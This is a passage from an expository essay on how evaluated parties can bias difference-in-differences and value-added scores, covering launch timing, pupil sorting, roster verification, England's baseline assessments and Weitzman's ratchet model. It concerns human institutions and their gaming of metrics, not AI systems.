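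Most comparison groups of eligible people who had not applied showed no such growth, so difference-in-differences tended to overstate the benefit of training. The size of the error varied with the months Smith chose as "before" and "after". Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, found that changes in employment status, such as becoming unemployed, predicted enrollment better than earnings did. Accounting for these changes removed much of the bias.

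### How the scored party can move the estimate

Nobody chose the timing in the hiring-freeze example, but if Northtown's job centre can decide when to launch the scheme, it can wait for a bad year and be credited with the extra 40 points when hiring recovers. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) analyses decisions to start a programme that depend on both permanent traits and past results, and shows that the recovery biases the estimate upward. Comparing only towns with the same recorded characteristics does not reliably solve the problem, because two towns may each have found work for 400 people, one because that is its normal figure and the other because of a freeze, and only the second town's figure will recover.

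The bias is the same whether or not anyone intended it. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) cites a survey of US governors about expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Residents' health was one factor in the governors' support. A governor who expands the programme because of an unusually bad year for health will get the same inflated estimate of its benefits as one who waited for such a year.

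If the job centre knows the launch date, it can also raise its score by postponing 30 placements from the year before the scheme begins to the year after. Northtown's figures become 370 and 510, and its score rises from 50 to (510 − 370) − 30 = 110. Each postponed placement adds two points because it lowers the starting figure by one and raises the final figure by one. Jobseekers could produce the same pattern innocently by waiting for the coaching to start. Economists have used a triple-differences comparison of North Carolina schools to look for effort held back in this way.

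An evaluator can limit bias from anticipation by ending the "before" period earlier. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) separates the date on which a government decides on a policy from the date on which it takes effect, and treats the decision as the intervention. This works if nobody acted on the plan before the decision. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, instead calculates the range of effects consistent with given amounts of anticipation and departure from parallel trends.

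The scored party can also affect the comparison group. The estimate then equals the effect on Northtown minus the effect on Southtown, so harm to Southtown counts as success. In the table, Northtown would have reached 430 and Southtown 530 without the scheme.

| What Northtown's job centre does | Northtown after | Southtown after | Score | Extra people in work, both towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches its jobseekers | 480 | 530 | 50 | +50 |
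| Coaches them, and fills 20 vacancies that Southtown's jobseekers would have got | 480 | 510 | 70 | +30 |
| Only hires away Southtown's advisers, which costs 50 people there a job | 430 | 480 | 50 | −50 |
| Coaches them, and teaches Southtown the method, which finds work for 40 people there | 480 | 570 | 10 | +90 |

The job centre gets its lowest score for the most useful thing it could do. It gets the same score for helping 50 of its own jobseekers find work as for putting 50 people in neighbouring Southtown out of work. Choosing Southtown by lottery would not prevent this, because the job centre could still put people there out of work after the draw. A larger comparison group would reduce the effect on the score. If the evaluator used the average of ten towns, putting 50 people out of work in one of them would add only 5 points.

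Contamination can also come from the evaluator's own method when places adopt a policy at different times. Abadie and his co-authors give an example with two states where nothing would change without the policy. The policy raises the outcome by 1 in its first period and by 4 in every later period. State 1 adopts it in period 2, and comparing its gain with State 2's unchanged outcome correctly gives 1. State 2 adopts it in period 3 and also gains 1, but the comparison is now State 1, whose outcome rises by 3 as the policy's effect there grows from 1 to 4. The estimate is therefore 1 − 3 = −2. A standard regression averages the two estimates and gives −0.5, even though the policy raised the outcome in both states. Evaluators can avoid this error by using only places that have not adopted the policy as comparisons.

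### Testing earlier trends

Researchers cannot observe how the treated group would have changed without the treatment, so they usually check whether the two groups moved together before it. This test can easily miss a difference in trends. Suppose two groups drift apart at a steady rate, the policy has no effect, and the researcher has one estimate from before the policy and an equally noisy one from after. The drift pushes both estimates equally far from zero. If the test detects the drift only half the time, the policy will also appear to have a statistically significant effect half the time, ten times as often as it should at the 5% significance level.

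Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* examined 12 papers from leading economics journals and calculated, for each one, how steep a steady drift would have to be for the usual test to detect it half the time. In the worst case, a drift of that size caused a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95 percent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 percent of the time. More data helps, but the test can still miss small drifts. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that, in simulations with 1,000 units, the test missed a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 37 percent of the time.

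Results that pass the test can be more biased than results in general. Researchers usually measure the trends before and after treatment relative to the last year before treatment. When the treated group is already gaining on the comparison group, a figure that happens to be low in that year hides the earlier gain and exaggerates the later one. In most of the papers Roth examined, the bias was larger among simulated results that passed the test than among all simulated results.

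Abadie and colleagues accept the criticism but still recommend testing. They imagine a pool of studies in which a share θ have diverging trends, and a test that catches half of those and rarely rejects a sound study. Discarding the studies that fail lowers the average bias as long as the flawed studies that pass are less than 2 − θ times as biased as flawed studies in general. If half the pool is flawed, the limit is 1.5. Testing did reduce the bias in their simulations, which were based on American divorce-law reforms.

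That is a good argument for testing when the drift is an accident, but it's less reassuring when someone has chosen the start date or the comparison. Suppose Northtown's hiring freeze had lasted two years and the evaluator had data only for those years. The town's figures would be equally depressed in both, its trend could look parallel to Southtown's, and the score would still be 40 too high. *Back to Feedback* (2025) explains more generally that the test detects choices related to the change in past luck, while the bias depends on the level of luck just before the start. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes that researchers adjust their samples and models until the earlier trends look flat. A job centre that commissions its own evaluation has an obvious reason to do the same.

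A comparison can pass the test for similar earlier trends and still give a misleading estimate. The National Supported Work programme trained disadvantaged American workers in the 1970s, and a randomised experiment estimated that it raised annual earnings by $1,794. To check difference-in-differences against that figure, Ghanem and colleagues compared 185 of the trainees with 15,992 people from outside the experiment and got $3,621, about twice as much. The groups' earlier trends differed by only $198, with a standard error of $280, so the difference was not statistically significant and the comparison passed the test.

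### Bounds on the departure

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, report how the conclusion changes as the assumption weakens, rather than a pass or a fail. In one version, the researcher assumes that the departure from parallel trends after treatment is at most M times the largest departure before it. Suppose the yearly changes in Northtown and Southtown differed by at most 15 before the scheme. Ignoring sampling error, M = 1 puts the scheme's effect between 35 and 65, and M = 2 puts it between 20 and 80. The range reaches zero when M is 50 ÷ 15, or about 3.3. A reader can then judge whether a departure that large is plausible. In *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?*, a tutorial on Medicaid expansion, the estimated effect can be distinguished from zero until M is between 1.5 and 2.

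Another version limits how sharply the difference in trends can bend from one period to the next. Here M = 0 means that the earlier divergence continues in a straight line, as *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains. It is easy to misread M = 0 as strict parallel trends, a stronger assumption, and *Big Wins, Small Net Gains* (2025), a study of new industries in Puerto Rico, describes it that way. The study's estimated effect on employment still stays well above zero at every value of M it tries.

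These bounds are only as reliable as the link between the earlier departures and the later one. In the hiring-freeze example, the true effect was 10, outside the range of 35 to 65 for M = 1. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) makes the related objection that two studies with identical earlier trends are judged equally robust, even if there is much more reason to worry about what happened later in one of them. If Northtown starts taking Southtown's vacancies only once the scheme begins, the earlier years won't show it, and an evaluator who sets M from those years will make the range too narrow.

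### Which reasons for starting are safe

Ghanem and colleagues instead ask what the treated party knew when it decided to start. Parallel trends holds for every decision rule based on that information only if the information does not help predict how the change in the untreated outcome will differ from the change common to everyone.

| What the decision depends on | What must be true without treatment |
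|---|---|
| Permanent traits | These traits do not predict the change |
| Last year's result | An unusually good or bad result persists in full, on average |
| The party's own gain and cost from treatment | Neither predicts the change |
| Anything, including next year's luck | Everyone's outcome changes by the same amount |

Ashenfelter's dip fails the condition for last year's result, because low earnings partly recover. Ghanem and colleagues work out the resulting bias when a fraction ρ of any gap persists:

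bias = difference in later luck + (ρ − 1) × initial gap

In 1975 the National Supported Work trainees earned $12,119 less on average than the comparison group. Judging from the data, 60 to 70 percent of such a gap would persist until 1978, so the second term alone gives a bias of about $3,700 to $4,800. If the groups' luck after 1975 differed as much as it had the year before, by −$2,049, the total bias falls to about $1,650 to $2,760. The actual error, measured against the experiment, was $1,827. Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics halved the initial gap and cut the error to $642.

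An agent trying to raise its score may know a good deal about its own future. A manager who has heard that the hiring freeze will end in January, for example, may launch the scheme that month to benefit from changes that would have happened anyway. When managers can use such knowledge, parallel trends is guaranteed to hold whatever they choose only if all towns would have changed by the same amount without the scheme, which is hardly ever true. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2026), in *When Should Pre-trends Be Parallel?*, conclude that tests of earlier trends cannot replace an argument about how the treated units were selected. For Northtown, that means finding out who set the launch date and what they knew about the freeze.

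## Are pupils and teachers moved around to raise value-added scores?

The person who draws up a school's class lists may be able to use them to raise value-added scores. People who complain about those lists tend to merge three claims: that schools sort pupils, that sorting biases teachers' scores, and that somebody sorts pupils in order to raise a score. Research has established beyond serious doubt that schools sort pupils. It also shows that sorting biases some scores, although the average bias in the experiments was small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Very few studies have tested whether anyone sorts pupils to raise scores, and the best evidence of deliberate placement is about teachers rather than pupils.

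### What a principal would have to know

A pupil of average ability who was ill on test day last year might have scored −0.5, half a standard deviation below average. If the model gives last year's score a weight of 0.7, it predicts −0.35 for this year. With an average teacher the pupil can expect to score 0, which beats the prediction by 0.35, and whoever teaches the class gets credit for a gain she didn't cause.

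A principal can exploit this only if they know which pupils' low scores were bad luck. Suppose ten pupils scored −0.5. Three were ill and will return to 0, while the other seven find the subject hard and will score −0.5 again.

| | Pupils | Predicted score | Expected score | Residual per pupil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill on test day | 3 | −0.35 | 0.00 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| Find the subject hard | 7 | −0.35 | −0.50 | −0.15 | −1.05 |

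A principal who knows about the illnesses can raise a favoured teacher's score by giving her the three unlucky pupils and sending the other seven to a colleague. If each class has 25 pupils and the rest match their predictions, her average residual is 1.05 ÷ 25, or 0.042, and the colleague's is −0.042. If a principal sees only the scores and gives her all ten pupils, this does not raise her score, because the total for the three cancels the total for the seven.

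The swap does not change the school's average, so a principal could use it to protect or reward one teacher but not to raise the whole school's rating.

If the model uses simple gains, with a weight of 1 on last year's score, the principal needs no inside knowledge. Dieterle, Guarino and colleagues (2014), in *How do Principals Assign Students to Teachers?*, work out the resulting bias when two teachers are compared:

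bias = (λ − 1) × difference between the classes' average scores last year

If the correct weight λ is 0.7 and one class started 0.5 lower than the other, its teacher's value-added score rises by −0.3 × −0.5, or 0.15. The principal could arrange that by giving her the pupils with the lowest results last year.

Older test scores can also give the principal an advantage if the model ignores them. In Rothstein's North Carolina data, adding two third-grade reading scores to the model cuts the weight on the fourth-grade score from 0.68 to 0.43. For a pupil who scored −0.5 in fourth grade but was average on both earlier tests, the prediction rises from −0.34 to −0.215. A principal who looked up the old scores could therefore find pupils likely to beat the simpler model's prediction by about an eighth of a standard deviation. If the model included those scores, the principal would need unrecorded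 information to find pupils likely to beat its predictions.

### What teachers know that the tests miss

*Validating Teacher Effect Estimates* treats unrecorded knowledge as a fairly minor concern. It suggests that school databases may hold the information that principals use to assign pupils, whereas researchers studying welfare programmes rarely learn why somebody chose a training course.

On the day of North Carolina's year-end exam, before anyone knew the results, teachers rated each pupil's mastery on a four-level scale that matched the exam's levels. *The Role of Teacher Private Information in Predicting Student Test Scores* (Aucejo, Gok Karci and Ugalde Araya, 2026) compares the ratings with the results, using more than 760,000 yearly records of fourth- and fifth-graders from 2007 to 2011. About 40 percent of the ratings differed from the pupil's exam level.

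Many of those disagreements reflected real knowledge. Among pupils with the same earlier scores and similar backgrounds, those whose teacher had rated them one standard deviation above their exam result scored about 0.18 higher the next year than those whose rating had matched the exam. This is roughly half the windfall in the example of the sick pupil. Replacing five pupils whose ratings matched their exam results with five who were rated one standard deviation above theirs would raise the average of a class of 25 by 0.036.

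Leaving out the ratings produced a forecast bias of 1.1 percent in mathematics and 3.1 percent in reading, and its sign means that teachers with high value-added scores had pupils very slightly less promising than their records implied. If schools had favoured the same teachers year after year by giving them pupils more promising than their records implied, the bias would have had the opposite sign. This is some evidence against widespread favouritism of this kind, but the test would not detect a favour done for one year only, and a four-level rating captures only part of what a teacher knows.

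The ratings mattered much more for individual teachers. When Aucejo and colleagues added them to the model, only 67 percent of the mathematics teachers and 63 percent of the reading teachers in the bottom 5 percent stayed there. When they instead shuffled the ratings at random among classmates, the rankings stayed almost unchanged, so the movement did not come merely from adding another variable. A state could include such ratings in its formula, but last year's teachers would then influence this year's baselines.

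### How often schools sort pupils

Dieterle and colleagues looked for sorting in the records of an unnamed south-eastern state from 2000–01 to 2007–08. They treated each grade in each school in each year as a separate case and kept those with at least two teachers, leaving 26,177 cases from 2,533 schools. For each case they fitted a multinomial logit, a model that estimates a pupil's probability of getting each teacher. They tested whether the previous year's mathematics score helped to predict which teacher a pupil got.

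The test found non-random class assignment in about 25 percent of cases in fourth and fifth grade and 67 percent in sixth. Many pupils in that state change schools for sixth grade, where classes are more specialised and the staff do not yet know the children. Chance explains few of the test's findings, since in simulations with random classes it gave a false alarm 5 percent of the time when a grade had 40 pupils and 1 percent of the time when it had 160 or more.

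These are shares of cases, not of schools. From one year to the next, a given grade in a given school switched between "sorted" and "not sorted" 35 to 38 percent of the time. Some schools may have changed their practice, and the test may have missed sorting in others. Once the researchers accounted for test scores, characteristics such as race and eligibility for free lunches seldom predicted which teacher a pupil had.

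Averages can hide this sorting. Dieterle and colleagues applied an older method to the same state, comparing the typical spread of scores within classes with the spread under random sorting and under perfect sorting. By this measure, the classes looked close to randomly sorted.

Schools in other states also sort pupils. Bosworth and Li (2013), in *Patterns in Student Assignment to Elementary School Classrooms*, examined all of the roughly 4.5 million pairs of North Carolina fifth-graders who could have shared a class in 2004, and estimated what made two pupils more likely to be classmates. Schools tended to put similar pupils together, much more so in magnet schools, which specialise in a theme such as science or the arts. They also found signs of grouping on traits researchers don't normally see. In Arizona, *The Random Assignment of Students Into Elementary Classrooms* (2014) found that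 schools overwhelmingly did not assign pupils at random, and that administrators, teachers and parents all played a large part in the decisions.

Grouping pupils by ability biases value-added scores less if schools then assign teachers to the groups at random, because the differences between groups tend to even out over the years. Dieterle and colleagues therefore tested whether schools matched pupils' past scores with teachers' past value-added. They found a statistically significant match in 15 percent of fourth-grade cases, 16 percent of fifth-grade cases and 42 percent of sixth-grade cases, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. Schools more often gave high-scoring pupils to teachers with high value-added than to teachers with low value-added. Where schools sorted pupils, teachers' rankings also varied more between value-added models.

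Most of this sorting was probably not an attempt to raise value-added scores. High-scoring pupils lower their teacher's score under a simple gain formula and make no difference under a model that gives last year's score the correct weight. In practice they can help a little, because noise in last year's test makes the estimated weight too small, and the teacher then gets credit for some of what strong pupils already knew. But the records end in 2008, before Race to the Top, the federal competition that promoted value-added scores in teacher evaluation.

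### The reasons principals give

Interviews and surveys mostly point to ordinary reasons for how pupils are assigned to classes. Bosworth and Li review a series of studies in which Burns and Mason asked principals how they formed classes. The principals generally valued random assignment and mixed classes, but were sometimes willing to make exceptions when parents or teachers asked. They also tended to put stronger pupils in classes that combined two grades, because such classes are harder to teach.

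St. John, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, found that educators tried to balance achievement across classes but only some succeeded, so classes can be unequal even where educators tried to make them equal. The successful schools used pupil data in a more structured way, and their principals helped gather and organise it.

*Strategic Staffing?* (Grissom, Kalogrides and Loeb, 2015) asked about 8,000 teachers in Miami-Dade County, Florida, how their classes were formed, although only 38 percent of those approached replied. Sixty-four percent said assistant principals took part, 51 percent named the principal, and 7 percent named parents. The teachers also rated, from 1 to 5, how much various factors counted in these decisions at their school.

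| Factor in assigning pupils | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The pupil's academic needs | 3.64 |
| The pupil's earlier test scores | 3.43 |
| The test scores of the teacher's former pupils | 3.05 |
| Mixing pupils of different achievement levels | 2.89 |
| Mixing disruptive and well-behaved pupils | 2.79 |
| The teacher's preferences or requests | 2.59 |

The rating of 3.05 suggests that schools consider a teacher's past results when they assign her a class, but it isn't evidence that they are trying to improve those results. A principal who sends struggling readers to a teacher with a good record in reading is doing what most parents would hope for. Less kindly, Rothstein mentions that a principal may assign troublemakers to a disliked teacher to drive her away. Under value-added evaluation, those pupils might also lower her score, whether or not the principal intended it.

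Self-reported reasons have a weakness, since hardly anyone will volunteer that they rigged a colleague's class, so unflattering answers are the most informative. In Cohen-Vogel's 2011 interviews, which Grissom and colleagues summarise, principals openly described hiring, moving and dismissing teachers to raise their schools' test results, which she called "staffing to the test". Moving teachers to raise a school's average results is different from moving pupils to raise a teacher's value-added score.

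### Before and after the scores carried stakes

A direct test of motive would compare class lists from before and after value-added scores began to affect pay or jobs. If principals responded by moving pupils, those likely to beat their predicted scores would become more concentrated in certain classes. Ratings like North Carolina's could identify those pupils in advance.

The nearest comparisons concern ratings for whole schools. Grissom and colleagues cite a study by Figlio and Getzler, who found that Florida schools classified more low-income and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled after the state introduced its testing regime, which kept those pupils' scores out of the school's rating. The reclassification happened mainly in poorer schools close to failing. Figlio separately compared pupils suspended over the same incident. Schools always punished low scorers more harshly than high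 scorers, and the gap widened during the testing period, but only in grades that took the tests.

Both studies are good evidence that some staff will change which pupils count when a rating depends on it. They are weaker evidence that staff manipulate class lists, because a school can raise its own rating by excluding a pupil but not by moving that pupil from one of its classes to another.

Even a strongly critical commentary from the National Education Policy Center, written when value-added evaluations were new, conceded that research had yet to produce "objective" evidence of similar gaming under them. It still considered gaming likely because of Campbell's law, the principle that people corrupt a measure more as more decisions depend on it. That prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often principals know enough to raise scores through sorting, or how many would want to.

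### Choosing which pupils count

Teachers can affect their scores without moving anyone if they help to decide which pupils are counted as theirs, a process called roster verification. States have good reason to ask for this help, because school databases contain mistakes, pupils change classes during the year, and two teachers may share a group.

Under the Ohio Department of Education's *2016 Roster Verification Guidelines* (2016), each teacher entered or confirmed the classes she had taught, the pupils in them, the months she had taught each pupil, and her percentage share of the responsibility. She did this between late April and mid-May, when she had known most of the pupils for most of a year. The principal reviewed and approved the lists by early June, and the value-added reports followed in the fall.

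Suppose a class of 25 has an average residual of 0.20 standard deviations, and one pupil will finish one standard deviation below the prediction. If the teacher leaves that pupil off her list, her average rises to (25 × 0.20 + 1) ÷ 24, or 0.25. If she claims only half the responsibility, and the formula weights pupils by her share, it rises to 5.5 ÷ 24.5, or about 0.22. Both changes raise her score without altering any pupil's prediction. A swap between classes lowers a colleague's score, and the colleague may complain, but a pupil whom no teacher claims lowers nobody's score.

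Ohio had safeguards against this. Battelle for Kids, which supported the software, explained in its *2015 Ohio RV FAQs* (2015) that a pupil could go unclaimed for one or more months, but the system then sent an alert for the principal or support staff to review. Some alerts had innocent explanations. Substitute teachers did not take part, so pupils could go unclaimed for the months when a substitute taught them. The check therefore relied on the principal knowing the circumstances and being willing to challenge the teacher.

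The Ohio Department of Education automatically excluded any pupil with 45 or more days of absence, excused or not, and told teachers to ignore attendance when they verified their lists. The exclusion is fair to a teacher who hardly saw the child, but it also means that a teacher's score may improve if a struggling pupil who has missed 40 days by March misses five more.

Ballou and Springer (2015), in *Using Student Test Scores to Measure Teacher Performance*, list opportunistic behaviour by teachers during roster verification and exam supervision as one of four underappreciated problems in evaluation systems. Their abstract presents it as something for designers to minimise and gives no figure for how often it happens. The Ohio documents also show an opportunity for such behaviour but contain no evidence of abuse. An auditor could look for it by checking whether pupils whom teachers removed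 from their rosters later fell further below their predictions than pupils who stayed. The results would need careful interpretation, because a pupil who changed classes mid-year may do badly for reasons that also justify the removal.

### Moving teachers out of the tested grades

There is much better evidence of deliberate placement for teachers than for pupils. Under No Child Left Behind, the federal law that made schools answerable for test results, Florida judged elementary schools on grades three to five. Kindergarten, first and second grade did not count directly, so a principal could improve the school's results by putting stronger teachers in the tested grades and weaker ones in the earlier grades.

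Grissom and colleagues followed Miami-Dade teachers from 2003–04 to 2011–12 and compared those who worked in the same school in the same year. Teachers whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics were about 8 percentage points more likely to have a tested class the following year. Teachers with higher value-added scores were also more likely to have one. Of the elementary teachers who left the tested grades, 63 percent went to second grade. Teachers in the early grades were more likely to move up to the tested grades if their pupils did well on a low-stakes district test.

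The pattern was stronger in schools where teachers reported that principals had more influence over assignments, and weaker where parents and pupils had more. This suggests that principals decided on the moves, although some teachers with poor results may have asked to leave the tested grades.

The evidence that accountability pressure drove the moves is less consistent. If pressure was the cause, the pattern should have been strongest in schools with the worst state grades, and Grissom and colleagues found no clear sign of this. *How School Accountability Systems Create Incentives for Principals to Assign Weaker Teachers*, a Scholars Strategy Network summary by one of the researchers, describes a stronger tendency in schools graded F. But in the working paper's results for average mathematics scores, that difference appears in only one of four comparisons, the one limited to teachers who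 stayed at the same school.

Two other studies that the researchers cite support the pressure explanation. Chingos and West found that lower-rated Florida schools were especially likely to keep effective teachers in tested classes. Fuller and Ladd found that No Child Left Behind led North Carolina schools to move better-qualified teachers up from the early grades and less-qualified ones down. Because Fuller and Ladd looked at the effect of the law itself, their study comes closer than the Miami-Dade study to showing that accountability pressure changed how schools assigned teachers.

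First- and second-graders whose teacher had just moved down from a tested grade gained 0.06 to 0.07 standard deviations less over the year than those whose teacher had not changed grade. Much of that gap is probably due to the teacher's unfamiliarity with the new grade, because pupils whose teacher had moved from one untested grade to another also gained about 0.05 less. Pupils who had a moved-down teacher in second grade still scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower at the end of third grade.

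Weaker early teaching can also lower the baselines for the tested grades. Suppose a district predicts third-grade results from a test at the end of second grade, with a weight of 0.7. If a pupil learned 0.07 less in second grade, the prediction falls by 0.049. If the pupil's third-grade result is only 0.025 lower, in line with the Miami-Dade figures, the third-grade teacher gains 0.024 without teaching any better. Florida's state tests began in third grade, so the loss there would first affect the baseline for fourth grade, which was predicted from third-grade scores.

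A gain of that size is too small to plan a school's staffing around. Florida's school grades also counted the share of pupils who met fixed standards, and a poor start makes those standards harder to reach. The principal's main reward was a stronger teacher in the tested classroom, and the lower baseline was a by-product. But an auditor who checked every record would find nothing wrong with that baseline, because the pupils really did arrive knowing less, just as Harbour's patients were sicker after a spring without early care.

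## Lowering the starting point: cautious marking and held-back effort

A progress score rewards a school as much for a low starting point as for a good result. A school that assesses its own pupils at the start can lower the recorded starting point by marking strictly. If last year's results set this year's target, a school can also lower the real starting point by teaching less than it could. The clearest evidence on strict marking comes from England, and the clearest on held-back teaching from North Carolina.

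### England's age-7 assessments

Many English children attend one all-through primary school from about 4 to 11. Others go to an infant school until 7 and then to a separate junior school. The assessment at 7, called key stage 1, was an infant school's final result, so infant schools benefited from high marks. All-through primaries benefited from low marks, because their pupils' progress to the national tests at 11 was measured from that assessment.

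The Department for Education's *Primary school accountability in 2025* (2025) sets out how a school's progress score is calculated. A 7-year-old gets 10 points in a subject for working at greater depth, 8 for meeting the expected standard and 6 for working towards it. The department averages the points for reading and writing, averages the result with mathematics, and groups pupils across the country who have similar points. A pupil's baseline is the average score their group achieves at 11. The school's progress score is the average difference between its pupils' actual scores and their baselines.

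In the department's example, Jamie gets 8 for reading, 6 for writing and 10 for mathematics, which makes 8.5 overall. Pupils grouped with him average 107.85 in mathematics at 11. Jamie scores 108, so his progress is +0.15. If his teacher had judged his mathematics to be only at the expected standard, he would have had 7.5 points overall. If pupils in that lower group averaged 105, his progress would be +3, and the stricter judgement would have added almost 0.05 to the score of a school with 60 pupils in the year. Ten such judgements would add nearly half a point, and about 9,000 schools score between −2 and +2.

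Junior schools had long complained that infant schools sent them pupils with inflated marks. In 2015 FFT Education Datalab, a group that analyses English school data, looked for evidence of this. Infant schools appeared suspiciously good at raising attainment between 5 and 7, and junior schools appeared poor at raising it between 7 and 11. But from 5 to 11, pupils who attended separate infant and junior schools made about the same progress as pupils in all-through primaries. Infant schools were therefore probably not teaching much better than primaries, nor junior schools much worse, and the problem seemed to lie in the assessment at 7.

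External markers had graded that assessment until 2003, when schools took over. Before the change, infant schools' results were only slightly higher than primaries'. Afterwards the gap widened sharply, mostly among high-attaining children, because teachers in primaries became reluctant to award Level 3, the grade for the strongest 7-year-olds. Datalab also followed infant schools that became part of all-through primaries. Their apparent advantage between ages 5 and 7 faded after the merger.

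Datalab concluded that primaries were marking low and found little sign that infant schools were marking high. The gap widened when teachers took control of the grades, which is good evidence that marking caused it. But the mergers and the equal progress from 5 to 11 are consistent with either explanation. An infant school that had been inflating its marks would also stop once a merger made those marks a starting point. The case against primaries therefore depends on how each group's marks moved after 2003, and a general change in standards at the same time could make that comparison harder to interpret.

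A later check by FFT Education Datalab, in 2019, suggests that infant schools were more lenient than primaries. Among schools that had uploaded both test scores and teachers' judgements, infant schools were more likely to judge that a pupil who scored 91 to 98 had reached the expected standard, for which the test required 100. Teachers as a whole were also more generous than the test. The test would have passed as many pupils as they did only if its threshold had been 97 in reading and 98 in mathematics. But the teachers may have been judging skills that the test missed, as their judgements correlated more closely than the test scores with the children's assessments from two years earlier.

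### Caution without cheating

Several explanations involve no dishonesty. Teachers in a primary school see the work of 10-year-olds and may expect more of a Level 3 pupil than infant school teachers do. The assessment researcher Dylan Wiliam, commenting on the 2015 analysis, pointed out that a level was meant to describe the same attainment at any age, while the curriculum differed by age. Teachers could therefore honestly disagree about what Level 3 meant.

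This explanation fits most of the evidence. A difference in expectations would matter only once teachers did the grading, and it would shrink when infant teachers joined a primary and began working with colleagues who taught older children. Separating expectations from incentives would require having outside markers grade the same pupils' work, or finding primaries where nothing depended on progress.

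Primary headteachers had another reason for caution. When the government converted levels into points, a child who barely reached Level 3 received the same demanding baseline as one who reached it easily. That is a fair objection to the formula, but a teacher who withholds Level 3 because of it is still choosing the grade for its effect on the progress score. Datalab did not call this cheating. Judging young children is highly subjective, and Datalab expected teachers with a strong incentive to be cautious to give the lower level when in doubt.

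Whatever the motive, widespread caution harms junior schools more than it helps primaries, because the baselines are national averages. Suppose 1,800 pupils attend primaries and 200 attend infant and then junior schools. In both groups, half the pupils are strong and will score 109 at age 11, and the other half will score 104. If teachers mark accurately, the strong pupils are placed at greater depth and the rest at the expected standard, and every school's progress score is zero. Now suppose primaries mark 250 of their 900 strong pupils down to the expected standard. The baseline for all pupils marked at that standard, which is their average score at 11, rises from 104 to 105.

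| | Accurate marking everywhere | Primaries mark 250 pupils down |
|---|---|---|
| Average primary | 0 | +0.06 |
| Junior schools | 0 | −0.50 |
| One primary that still marks accurately | 0 | −0.50 |

Primaries gain almost nothing as a group, because their losses on the other pupils offset most of their gains on the strong ones. But a single primary that marks accurately falls half a point behind, so each has a reason to keep marking cautiously. In 2023 FFT Education Datalab still described the progress measures as biased against junior and middle schools.

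### A test on entry

In 2017 ministers decided to move the starting point to reception, the first year of primary school. The UK government's *Primary assessment in England* (2017) gives two main reasons. A baseline at age 7 gave schools no credit for their first three years of teaching, and respondents had raised concerns about using teachers' own assessments.

The UK government's *2026 reception baseline assessment* (2026) contains the current rules. A member of school staff gives each child the test within six weeks of the child's arrival. The child answers by speaking, touching a screen or moving toy bears. Software marks some answers and the member of staff marks the rest. The school receives short written statements about each child's performance but no numerical scores, and the government will use the scores only to calculate progress at age 11.

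Without the scores, a school can't identify the pupils with the lowest baselines and concentrate on them, or check whether strict marking has worked. But it can still lower the scores. A teacher can test a shy child in the first week instead of the sixth, or mark a mumbled answer wrong. In a 2015 survey cited in the government's 2017 document, 27 percent of responding school leaders planned to hold a previous version of the baseline sooner than their usual entry assessments, to maximise the progress they could show. This was an unusually candid admission, though it doesn't show how many went through with the plan.

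The safeguards are light. The government plans no monitoring visits in 2026–27. It will review the data for oddities, such as tests that staff complete outside school hours, and exclude affected pupils from the progress measure if it finds maladministration. These checks could catch someone who invents answers but are less likely to catch a teacher who is consistently strict. A better check would compare the answers that staff mark with those that the software marks. At schools where staff are marking down, children should do unusually badly on the staff-marked answers and normally on the rest.

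Delay weakens the incentive to mark strictly, because a low mark in reception raises the school's score only seven years later, when the headteacher may have left. The first measures that use the entry test will cover pupils who finish primary school in 2028.

Until then, England has gone back to the age-7 baseline. The pandemic had stopped the age-7 assessments for two year groups, so the government published no progress measures for 2023–24 or 2024–25. It considered substituting three other early assessments but rejected them all on statistical grounds. Pembroke (2026) reports in *Primary Accountability* that on 7 September 2026 schools downloaded their first progress data since 2023, and that by early November the figures were also in the data summaries of Ofsted, the schools inspectorate.

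The Department for Education's *Key stage 2 attainment* (2026) schedules public release of the scores for December 2026. These scores depend on judgements that teachers made in 2022, and next year's will use the same method. Tes' *How schools will be measured under DfE reforms* (2026) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of school accountability on 30 November. The timetable for 2028 predates that announcement.

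### Weitzman's model of the ratchet effect

Strict marking changes the record without affecting what children learn, but a target that rises with past results can reduce their learning. It does so through the ratchet effect, in which people hold back now because good performance raises later targets. Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, sets out the standard model, which the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1980.

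A worker produces y_t in year t, and her target is a fraction α of what she produced the year before. She earns b for each unit above the target and loses b for each unit below it:

pay in year t = b(y_t − αy_(t−1))

Producing y costs her C(y) in effort, and each further unit costs more than the last. She gives next year a weight of δ relative to this year, and chooses her output to maximise

Σ δᵗ [b(y_t − αy_(t−1)) − C(y_t)]

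An extra unit this year earns her b. It also raises next year's target by α, which costs her αb next year, or δαb in today's terms. She therefore works until the cost of one more unit, C′(y), equals what is left:

b(1 − δα) = C′(y)

If the target did not depend on her past output, the condition would be b = C′(y). Suppose b = 10, α = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and C(y) = y²/2, so that C′(y) = y. She produces 10 with an independent target and 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.8 with the ratchet.

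She has good reason to stay there, because producing 10 for a single year would raise her next target from 2.24 to 8. She would be 25.92 better off that year, after allowing for the extra effort, but the higher target would then reduce her pay by 57.6, or 51.84 in today's terms. A fixed salary on top of the scheme would not change her choice.

| Share of past output in the target (α) | Weight on next year (δ) | Output |
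|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 10 |

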